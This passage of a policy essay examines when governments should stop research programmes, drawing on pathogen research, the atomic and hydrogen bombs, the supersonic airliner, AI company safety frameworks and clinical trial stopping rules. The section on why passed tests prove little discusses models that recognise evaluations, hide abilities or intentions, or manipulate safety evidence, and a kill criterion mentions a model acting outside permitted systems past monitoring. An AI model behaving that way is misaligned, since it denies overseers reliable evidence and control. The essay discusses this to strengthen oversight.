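The published figures don't settle this question. NIH told GAO that it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving a specified list of dangerous agents and toxins, but many would not have involved enhancement. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* notes that GAO had asked the department to define "reasonably anticipated". The department had still not done so as of December 2025, nearly three years later.

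### The 2025 order and the new policy

A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to have agencies stop funding dangerous work in the meantime (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing it. The policy appeared on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order.

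Meanwhile, the agencies had no finished policy for deciding which projects to stop. In June 2025 NIH announced that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in certain foreign countries and suspend the others. Its infectious diseases institute listed the projects that might qualify, then removed the ones it decided did not. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered the staff to submit the full list, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

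The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis, says Memoli's decision added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe. The American Society for Microbiology protested in its *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* that NIH had suspended dozens of grants, including work long recognised as essential to public health.

Until 2025 critics had accused NIH staff of referring too few projects, and now they accused its leadership of stopping too many. Both complaints arose because the criterion was so vague that whoever controlled the list could decide the outcome. Memoli had a fair point that the institute should not clear its own projects. But overruling the experts without another competent reviewer in place reduced the risk of missing projects that should be stopped while increasing the risk of stopping projects that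 should continue.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) deals with part of this problem. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires a review of work that might turn into it. Researchers must declare in writing whether their proposal is covered, and their institution must certify the declaration. A single review body for the whole government makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. Each year it may also audit a random sample of up to 25 per cent of the declarations that a proposal is not covered, which should discourage at least deliberate omissions.

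If a project already under way may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must halt it immediately and report it within 24 hours. Failure to recognise and report it can lead to up to five years of ineligibility for federal life sciences funding. This is close to a complete safety criterion, although it applies to a single project rather than a whole programme and depends on the researcher noticing the danger.

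The 2014 exception has also become harder to use. An agency head can request a faster review, with a 30-day target, for work that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. To do so, the agency head must consult the President's science and security advisers, and the project still goes through the review body.

The policy has weaknesses too. The review body is nominally independent, but the funding agencies set it up and decide whether to follow its recommendations. Banning privately funded research would need a new law. Purely computational work is mostly exempt, including the design of new biological agents on a computer, although the science office will monitor how AI affects the field.

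The definition is also broad, covering any work with a "substantial risk" of certain outcomes that could have significant negative consequences for society. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, said the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a representative of American microbiologists argued that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

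The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review. The policy gives them until mid-January 2027 to finish the guidance, but the suspension doesn't lapse if they are late. This prevents dangerous research from going ahead because nobody stopped it, but it also lets officials end a project by failing to issue the guidance or set up the review.

### The atomic bomb after Germany

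None of these projects had a foreign competitor whose success the government feared. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began largely because American and British scientists thought Germany might build one first. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists were far from building a bomb. The project continued, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and tested its first bomb that July. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, later recalled that its staff had worked hardest after the surrender.

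Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he explained that he had joined only to deter Germany from using a bomb, and that this reason no longer applied. Some colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work and wanted to leave the debate until after the test. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. Security officers falsely accused Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

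Nobody had written down that the project depended on the German threat, so nothing required a review when the threat disappeared. A condition that tested the reason for the programme, which Clinch River also lacked, would at least have prompted a review, though the outcome might have been the same. Roosevelt and Churchill had already discussed using the bomb against Japan in September 1944, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was also thinking about the Soviet Union. Whether the project should have stopped depends on one's view of the war with Japan, but nobody outside a very small group was ever really asked to decide. A secret AGI project that began as a race with one country could just as easily continue as a race with another.

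### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American officials then had to decide whether to begin a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and several members had helped to build the atomic bomb. In October, all eight members present advised against a crash programme.

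They gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years. But they objected that a weapon with no practical limit on its power would mainly be useful for killing civilians, and that the existing American bombs were enough to deter a Soviet attack. Six members wanted the United States never to build it. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed asking other countries to make the same promise, and thought American instruments could probably detect a test if a country broke it.

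The commission itself opposed the programme by three votes to two. But the committee and the commission could only advise the President. Military leaders, influential members of Congress and scientists such as Edward Teller pressed for the bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three main advisers on the question for seven minutes. According to one of them, Truman asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of comparable design in 1955.

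Historians still disagree about whether restraint would have worked. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited. If the Soviets had built a hydrogen bomb first, he thought, very large atomic bombs would have been enough until the United States caught up. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Both may be right, since York's argument does not depend on the Soviets stopping too.

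The case is evidence against the view that insiders always protect their own field. These reviewers knew the subject as well as anyone, and many had worked on the atomic bomb, yet they advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. They lacked the power to stop it, and they were not protected later. In 1954 the commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges. A reviewer who advises stopping a state AI programme should not have to fear the same, so the law that creates the review would need to protect its members' clearances and jobs.

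### The supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner. The government paid most of the development cost, and Boeing won the contract. The Anglo-French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 had both flown by early 1969, well ahead of the American design. Even so, the House voted narrowly against further funding in March 1971, and the Senate did the same by 51 votes to 46. An attempt to revive the project failed in May.

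The economic case against the American supersonic airliner was strong. Airlines doubted that they could fill the aircraft at the fares it would need, and economists as far apart as Paul Samuelson and Milton Friedman opposed the subsidy. In 1969 a panel under the physicist Richard Garwin advised the White House to end government support, but the administration kept the report secret until after the votes in Congress.

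The environmental case combined a known harm, sonic booms, with a newer and more speculative one, damage to the ozone layer. The government had tested sonic booms over Oklahoma City for six months in 1964, and about a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with them. One scientist raised the ozone concern before Congress in March 1971, but Harold Johnston's influential paper on nitrogen oxides from aircraft engines came out that August, after the programme had ended.

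The environmental and economic objections also overlapped. If sonic booms kept the aircraft from flying at full speed over land, airlines could not use that speed between New York and Los Angeles, and Boeing would sell fewer aircraft. Environmental groups organised much of the opposition and probably won votes that an argument about subsidies would not have. But it seems unlikely that Congress would have cancelled a profitable aircraft on environmental grounds alone in 1971.

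The rival supersonic airliner programmes gained little by continuing. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the British and French national airlines, and the Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Who could stop it | Safety criterion beforehand | Visibility of the harm | Feared rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE balloon test | Research councils and the team | Yes | Distant and hypothetical | None | Team cancelled the test |
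| Pathogen research, 2014 | White House and funding agencies | No | Recent accidents at federal laboratories | None | 10 of 21 projects exempted |
| Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | The President | No | Secret | Germany, then Japan and the Soviet Union | Continued |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | The President | No | Clear, but to few people | Soviet Union | Went ahead |
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Congress | No | Many people had heard the booms | Britain, France and the Soviet Union | Cancelled |

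Governments seem more likely to stop research when its harm is visible, but visible harm doesn't always decide the outcome. The members of the General Advisory Committee understood what a hydrogen bomb would do and still lost the argument, while the SPICE team gave up a test that could hardly have hurt anyone. Public decision-making was also associated with stopping. Congress debated the airliner in public and voted on its funding, whereas a handful of people decided about the bombs.

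The effect of rivalry depends mostly on what a government expects to lose by stopping. Members of Congress who voted against the American supersonic airliner risked losing exports and prestige to Europe, while Truman thought that forgoing the hydrogen bomb would put the country's security at risk. The airliner may be the better comparison for many public AI programmes, including most AI for science, although people usually treat AI like the hydrogen bomb when they argue that the United States can't stop AI development because its rivals won't.

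A government may stop dangerous research even when it has a military rival. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, although the Soviet Union was still the main enemy. His advisers doubted the weapons' military value and feared that other countries would copy them. The United States could stop without a reliable way to check on the Soviet Union because it had nuclear weapons to rely on instead. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning biological weapons and secretly expanded its own programme.

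These famous, mostly American cases are too few to show which factor matters most. The two projects that continued were secret, military and controlled by a president, so their histories cannot separate the effect of rivalry from the effects of those three factors. The cases also leave out quiet refusals. When a funding agency rejects a dangerous proposal at the start, there is no controversy for historians to study, so governments may turn down such work more often than the famous cases suggest. Only SPICE had criteria written beforehand, and they applied to a small test that its own leader had doubts about, so the historical record offers almost no evidence on whether such criteria could stop a large programme that its government badly wants.

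## Which safety findings should stop an AI programme?

AI companies have written more safety criteria in advance than governments have. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do if they find one. A government could borrow much of this for a state programme, though the parts about stopping have been the least stable.

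### What company frameworks contain

A typical framework has a capability threshold, a set of required safeguards and a promise to pause if the safeguards are not ready. Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to help a biology student make a dangerous virus. Any model above the threshold must have filters that block requests for such help, and strong protection against theft. If tests in March show that a new model is above the threshold, but the filters will not work until June, the company holds the model back for three months.

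Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers AI that could help people with basic technical training, and the higher one covers AI that could replace the rare experts able to develop new weapons. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers the automation of research, especially AI research, because faster progress could bring the other dangers sooner.

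*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each company on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

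| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best company on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The scores cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and some of the marking was subjective. The standards also come from industries with decades of practice. The table is still useful to a government. Governance has the most room for improvement because good examples already exist, and naming a decision-maker requires no new science. Analysing the risks is harder, and even the best companies do it poorly by this standard.

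Most of the frameworks describe stopping in phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which leave carrying on as the default. They also do not make clear who has the final say. No company scored 25 per cent or more on defining how much risk it would accept.

### How the promises to stop have changed

Anthropic's policy is the easiest to trace because the company publishes a log of changes. The original version, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind.

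The policy led Anthropic to release a new model, Claude Opus 4, with stricter safeguards in May 2025, because the company could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for weapons. The safeguards were ready in time, so Anthropic did not have to act on its promise to pause. It has since loosened the policy in several steps.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A general argument that a model is well below the thresholds replaces tests specified in advance |
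| March 2025 | The company drops a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before its models need them |
| May 2025 | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | The company drops the promise to pause and ties its commitments to delay to competitors' conduct |
| July 2026 | The company narrows its definition of dramatically faster AI research |

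Some of these changes have good reasons. Anthropic explains that tests fixed in advance can miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The tests used in progress criteria also go out of date. But a government can let reviewers update a test without letting the programme change the consequence of failing it.

The February 2026 change was the most important. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training beyond a set threshold unless it could be certain of safety. The company now argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

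Reactions to version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) were mostly critical. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a "rather negative" first reaction but stresses that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

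Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving a model past its threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risks, it will delay until its own precautions are as good.

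Anthropic concedes in its policy that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies. Neither situation applies in a close race between companies with uneven safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but its default is to continue.

### The threshold that Anthropic met in 2026

The threshold for automated AI research had its first real test in 2026. A company meets it if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if better chips and methods together normally multiply a developer's effective computing power by nine in a year, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81. A doubling counts whether the company has observed it or only expects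 it.

Measuring AI models' ability to automate research has proved difficult. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR explains that the models had become too capable for Anthropic's tests, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that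 the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

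Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, wrote in a personal capacity that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

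In November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. By then the company and its critics agreed that it had met the threshold, but disagreed about whether it had done so months earlier.

A threshold of two cannot settle such a dispute when the estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, because whoever chooses the estimate also decides when the criterion is met. A government could avoid this by stating how confident the reviewer must be. For example, the programme could meet the criterion unless the reviewer is 90 per cent confident that the figure is below two. Anthropic would almost certainly have met that version in August, because the central estimate was just under two.

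Meeting the threshold required Anthropic to get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, but did not oblige it to stop. Then, on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training the next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company had put off pretraining, the long first stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the reasons in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The company wanted better security and alignment (making a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend) than it had at the time, and no incident had prompted the decision.

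This is close to what the abandoned promise would have required. It also came a month after Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the company's securities filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. So a developer can stop without a binding rule. But Anthropic chose the standard, when to stop and for how long, and nobody outside the company could have insisted on any of these.

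The delay may also have achieved little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer pause.

| Measure | Median effect in the group's model |
|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive two to three days later |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research arrives about two weeks later |
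| Wait 60 to 90 days before doing so | Full automation of AI research arrives about two months later |

The forecasts are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. Research carried on during the six weeks, so the next model will start from better methods, which probably explains the small effect. A pause clause for a state programme must therefore specify which work stops. If it covers only the largest training runs, the programme can run smaller experiments during the pause and lose almost no time.

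### Why a passed test proves little

A model may pass a safety test because it is safe, or because it behaves better when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in 96 per cent of cases, one model considered that it might be in an evaluation. This does not show that the model behaved better as a result, but testers can no longer assume that a model will act the same way in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

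Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that safe models always pass a safety test. If the test catches 90 of the dangerous models, 910 models pass and ten of them, or about 1 per cent, are dangerous. If dangerous models usually recognise the test, so that it catches only 20, then 980 models pass and 80 of them, or about 8 per cent, are dangerous. That is only slightly below the 10 per cent rate before testing. In both cases, any model that fails is dangerous, because safe models always pass.

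Test awareness is one of several difficulties. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are becoming harder to measure. AI systems also do a growing share of the research that safety assessments rely on. Anthropic warns that at its highest threshold, much of the key evidence could be suspect because the models might have manipulated it.

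If the burden of proof is on a reviewer to show that a model is dangerous, a poor test helps the programme, because the model passes and work continues. Requiring the programme to show that the model is safe enough makes a poor test count against it, which gives the programme a reason to pay for better ones. The programme also has the data, staff and money, so it is better able than an outsider to prove its case.

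Passing tests should never be enough on its own. Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument that developers use in safety cases: that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it had one, and that it is unlikely to attempt harm. A model that recognises tests could hide its abilities or its intentions. Arguments about controls are less vulnerable to this, because engineers can assume the worst about the model and check whether it could get past locks and monitoring.

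A reviewer can ask for an adequate argument that the programme's next step is safe. This standard would let some work proceed even if nobody can prove an advanced AI system safe in general, because an experiment on isolated computers needs much less evidence than giving a model access to a government network.

### Four criteria for a state programme

Under each criterion below, the programme first takes a step it can reverse, and ends the work only if the problem persists. A restriction limits who may use a model and for what. A pause stops all work meant to produce a more capable model, including small experiments, while safety research continues. The numbers are illustrative.

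**A dangerous capability without matching safeguards**

If the review board cannot rule out that a model would substantially help a small team without specialists make a biological weapon, the programme restricts the model to approved staff within 24 hours. It also pauses until an outside team has tried for 30 days to defeat the safeguards and failed. If no safeguards have passed this test within 12 months, the programme ends its work on more capable models.

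Restriction comes first because the danger lies mainly in who uses the model, and vaccine researchers may have good uses for it. The words "cannot rule out" put the burden of proof on the programme. A full clause would list several capabilities, but a list written in 2026 will miss some dangers, and most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown dangers. The board should therefore be able to add to the list by itself, but removing an item should require a vote of the legislature.

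**A serious incident or security breach**

If an outsider copies a model's weights, or a model acts outside its permitted systems and monitoring fails to stop it, the programme pauses, shuts down the affected model and informs the board within 24 hours. Work resumes when the board confirms that the programme has found and fixed the cause. A second incident with the same cause within two years ends the programme.

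Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its original safeguards. Pausing the programme after a theft cannot recover the weights, but it keeps the programme from building a better model that the same thieves could steal.

Stopping a programme after a harm or near miss requires no forecast, but the decision comes only after the event. This criterion also gives staff a motive to hide incidents, so concealment needs a heavier penalty than the incident itself, and people who report incidents need protection. The American policy on pathogen research likewise requires an immediate halt and penalises failure to report the danger.

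**No adequate safety case by a set date**

> The programme submits a safety case before any training run that uses more than four times the effective computing power of the last approved run. The run does not start until the board approves the case. If the board rejects three cases in a row, or has approved none by 31 December 2029, funding for more capable models lapses.

Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. If methods improve threefold in a year, the same chips do the work of three times as many, and a limit on chips alone would not account for this. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a state AGI project, the project could wait at a checkpoint for years. The limit on rejections prevents this.

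A safety case can be inadequate even if its conclusion is true. METR criticised the argument in Anthropic's February report, though the risk may well have been as low as the company thought. The report would still fail under this criterion, because the board has to judge the evidence it has been given.

Lifland thinks disputed judgements of this kind are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, and would rather cap the computing power used to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026) set out such a plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, an independent auditor would verify the disclosures, and research on capabilities would get at most 15 per cent of the computing power. They roughly estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a runaway improvement of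 AI by AI.

A cap is easier to audit than a safety case, but it slows safe and dangerous work alike and gives the government no criterion for stopping the programme. It would work better as a limit on speed alongside the safety case than as a replacement for it.

**Loss of independent access**

> The programme pauses automatically if the review team goes 14 days without the access listed in the annex, or if the programme removes from the team's report to the legislature anything the team considers important to its conclusions. The programme ends if it has not restored access within 90 days.

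This is the easiest of the four to apply because nobody has to judge how dangerous a model is. It also protects the other three, which depend on what reviewers can see. Companies have not accepted anything like it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. It did neither, but the review relied entirely on the company's own report. The embedded evaluators who came later have more access, but they cannot stop anything either.

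A state programme that reports to a legislative committee with security clearance cannot reasonably object, as a company can, that published details would help its competitors. A reviewer who wants the programme closed might complain without good cause about a lack of access, so a judge should be able to settle disputes within the 14 days.

### A government has no regulator above it

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic who writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes the ability to judge a risk from the ability to hold back because of it (Carlsmith, 2026, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*). A state programme could judge risk very well and still have nobody able to restrain its work.

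Current proposals mostly give the government the power to stop a programme. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its release, its training or its use inside a company. The government would have to follow a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects "many huge problems" with this power but supports it because the alternative is to trust the companies.

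If the government is also the developer, it would regulate itself under the same law. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but fining a ministry would be pointless because it only moves public money from one account to another.

Governments have dealt with this conflict before by separating promotion from regulation. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up and created a separate commission to regulate civilian reactors, with power to shut them down. Oversight of nuclear weapons sites is weaker. Since 1988 they have been overseen by a safety board that can only make recommendations, which the Energy Secretary may reject. A state AGI project under military control would probably get a similar advisory board unless its founding law gave a regulator the power to stop it.

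That law could state that the rules for private developers also bind public ones. Defence exemptions are the main threat to this. The EU's AI Act, for instance, does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Private contractors would probably do much of the work, and a regulator can act against them directly, so the law should hold them to the safety criteria even when a ministry tells them to continue.

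Making a halt the default can also help. If the data centre may start a large training run only with a fresh authorisation from the regulator, which expires after 90 days, the ministry cannot continue the programme by ignoring an unwelcome finding. It has to obtain the authorisation or openly break the law.

None of this would stop a president and a legislature who both want to continue the programme. They can change the law, and in a democracy they are entitled to. The criterion would at least force them to do so in public and require somebody to sign the change.

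### What if a rival continues?

The most common argument against stopping is that a less careful rival would take the lead. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a kill criterion in principle, but it doesn't specify a measure, a date or a reviewer.

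The argument is stronger for a company than for a government. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that stops for long will fall behind. A government can order all its own companies to stop together, which leaves only foreign rivals. Amodei also says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A full stop of six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. The argument hardly applies to a country that trails the frontier, as South Korea does, because it has no lead to lose, though by pausing it would lose sales and some independence.

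Rivalry also makes some safety findings more serious. If spies can copy a model's weights, every month of further work helps the rival too. If engineers cannot control a model, the country that builds it is probably the first to suffer, whatever happens abroad. The argument from rivalry is strongest for dangers that depend on who owns the technology, such as its military use. The hydrogen bomb was one such danger, since the United States never feared that its own bomb would escape.

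A government can also limit its risk by making its pause conditional. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading company stop work on capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others do not follow. The company could first define the pause to fit its own teams, then adjust the definition to suit other companies and countries.

Suppose a country is nine months ahead and pauses for three. If the rival carries on, the country resumes with a lead of about six months. If the rival pauses too, the lead stays at nine months and both sides gain three months for safety work. The country knows in advance the most it can lose, provided the pause is shorter than the lead and its estimate of the lead is right.

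The main weakness of a conditional pause is that a developer may struggle to tell whether its rival has stopped. Irving points out that a promise to pause only if others do is not always easier to get than an unconditional one, because it obliges a developer to act on ambiguous evidence about everyone else. Verified reports on chip use would reduce the ambiguity if the rival accepted inspectors. The United States and China have so far agreed on much less. Amodei mentions a planned hotline between them for reporting AI incidents, which they could use to announce a pause but not to verify one.

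Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland and Amodei disagree largely about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than any American lead. If that is right, a pause by one country can allow time for negotiation but not for solving the safety problem.

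A safety criterion can take rivals into account without being waived whenever someone mentions one. Anthropic's policy requires a delay only if the company has good evidence about its competitors, so without that evidence it can continue. A state programme could do the reverse and pause unless the intelligence services certified that a named rival was likely to overtake it during the pause. The certificate would expire after three months. Officials could still exaggerate the threat, as they have with weapons, but someone would at least have to restate the case each time the certificate expired. Nobody on the Manhattan Project had to do that once the German threat had disappeared.

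## How strict should the threshold be?

A government that writes a kill criterion has to choose its numbers, such as how many missed milestones or rejected safety cases it will accept. A stricter threshold means fewer missed stops but more wrongful ones. The right threshold depends on how bad each error would be and how well the test separates good programmes from bad ones.

### A worked example

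A ministry believes its AI programme has a 40 per cent chance of being viable. If finished, a viable programme will produce something worth €10 billion and an unviable one will produce nothing. The programme has two reviews, and at either one, finishing would cost another €1.5 billion. Finishing is worthwhile if the chance of viability is above 15 per cent, because 15 per cent of €10 billion is €1.5 billion.

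At each review, viable programmes miss their milestone 30 per cent of the time, because good teams have delays too, while unviable programmes miss it 80 per cent of the time.

| | Viable | Unviable | Chance of viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| After one miss | 120 | 480 | 20% |
| After two misses | 36 | 384 | 9% |

The ministry should continue after one miss and stop after two. Strict rules are expensive because a wrongful stop costs the ministry €8.5 billion (the value of success minus the cost of finishing), while a missed stop costs €1.5 billion.

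| Rule | Viable programmes stopped | Unviable programmes finished | Cost of both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 600 | €900 billion |
| Stop after a miss at the first review | 120 | 120 | €1,200 billion |
| Stop after a miss at either review | 204 | 24 | €1,770 billion |
| Stop after misses at both reviews | 36 | 216 | €630 billion |

With these numbers, having no rule is better than stopping at the first miss. But if success were worth only €3 billion, each error would cost €1.5 billion, and stopping at the first miss would be the best of the four options by a small margin.

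The table doesn't include the cost of work between the reviews. After one miss, committing to finish is worth €500 million on average. Waiting for the second review is worth €950 million, because the ministry avoids spending €1.5 billion on programmes that miss again. The ministry should therefore wait if the extra work costs less than the difference, €450 million.

The starting estimate of 40 per cent matters as much as the results do. A sceptic who started at 20 per cent would fall to 9 per cent after one miss and stop, while an enthusiast who started at 60 per cent would still be at 17 per cent after two misses and continue. The ministry should write down its estimate before the first review so that supporters can't say after a miss that they had been more confident all along.

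A miss is also weaker evidence if managers can game the milestone. Suppose managers of unviable programmes pick easy test cases, so that these programmes miss only 40 per cent of the time. One miss then leaves a 33 per cent chance that a programme is viable, two leave 27 per cent, and it would take five in a row to bring the chance below 15 per cent. A milestone that is hard to game, such as a test on cases the team has never seen, would help more than a higher pass mark on the old one.

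The calculation so far treats the two misses as independent, but they often have a common cause, such as a late data centre. Suppose that, after a first miss, viable programmes miss again 70 per cent of the time and unviable ones 90 per cent. After two misses, the chance that the programme is viable is then 16 per cent, just enough to continue. If the first miss made the second certain, the second would add no information and the chance would stay at 20 per cent.

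The ministry can reduce this problem by testing different things at the two reviews. It can also ask an outside reviewer to find out why the programme missed the first milestone, since managers usually blame something outside their control.

### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medicine has the most developed rules for stopping studies early. In a typical drug trial, some patients receive the drug and others a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know who received which. Somebody has to check for harm during the trial, but if the company running it saw the results as they came in, it could change the trial to get the answer it wanted.

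Companies running clinical trials often appoint an independent data monitoring committee of doctors and at least one statistician. The committee sees the results for each group and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires one only for certain emergency trials, but its draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), strongly recommends one whenever patients risk death or serious harm.

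Under this guidance, members should have no continuing financial ties to the company or its direct competitors, apart from their pay for serving. People with well-known strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable too. Excluding them deals with shared optimism, which ordinary conflict-of-interest rules miss. But a public programme that copied this rule would also lose the rivals who make useful critics. The committee should agree on a written charter before it sees any results, and the company still makes the final decision.

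Drug trials usually accept a 5 per cent risk of declaring a useless drug effective. If a committee applies that standard every time it looks at the results, the overall risk exceeds 5 per cent, because a useless drug has several chances to pass by luck. In *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, the risk rose above 8 per cent with two looks and 11 per cent with four.

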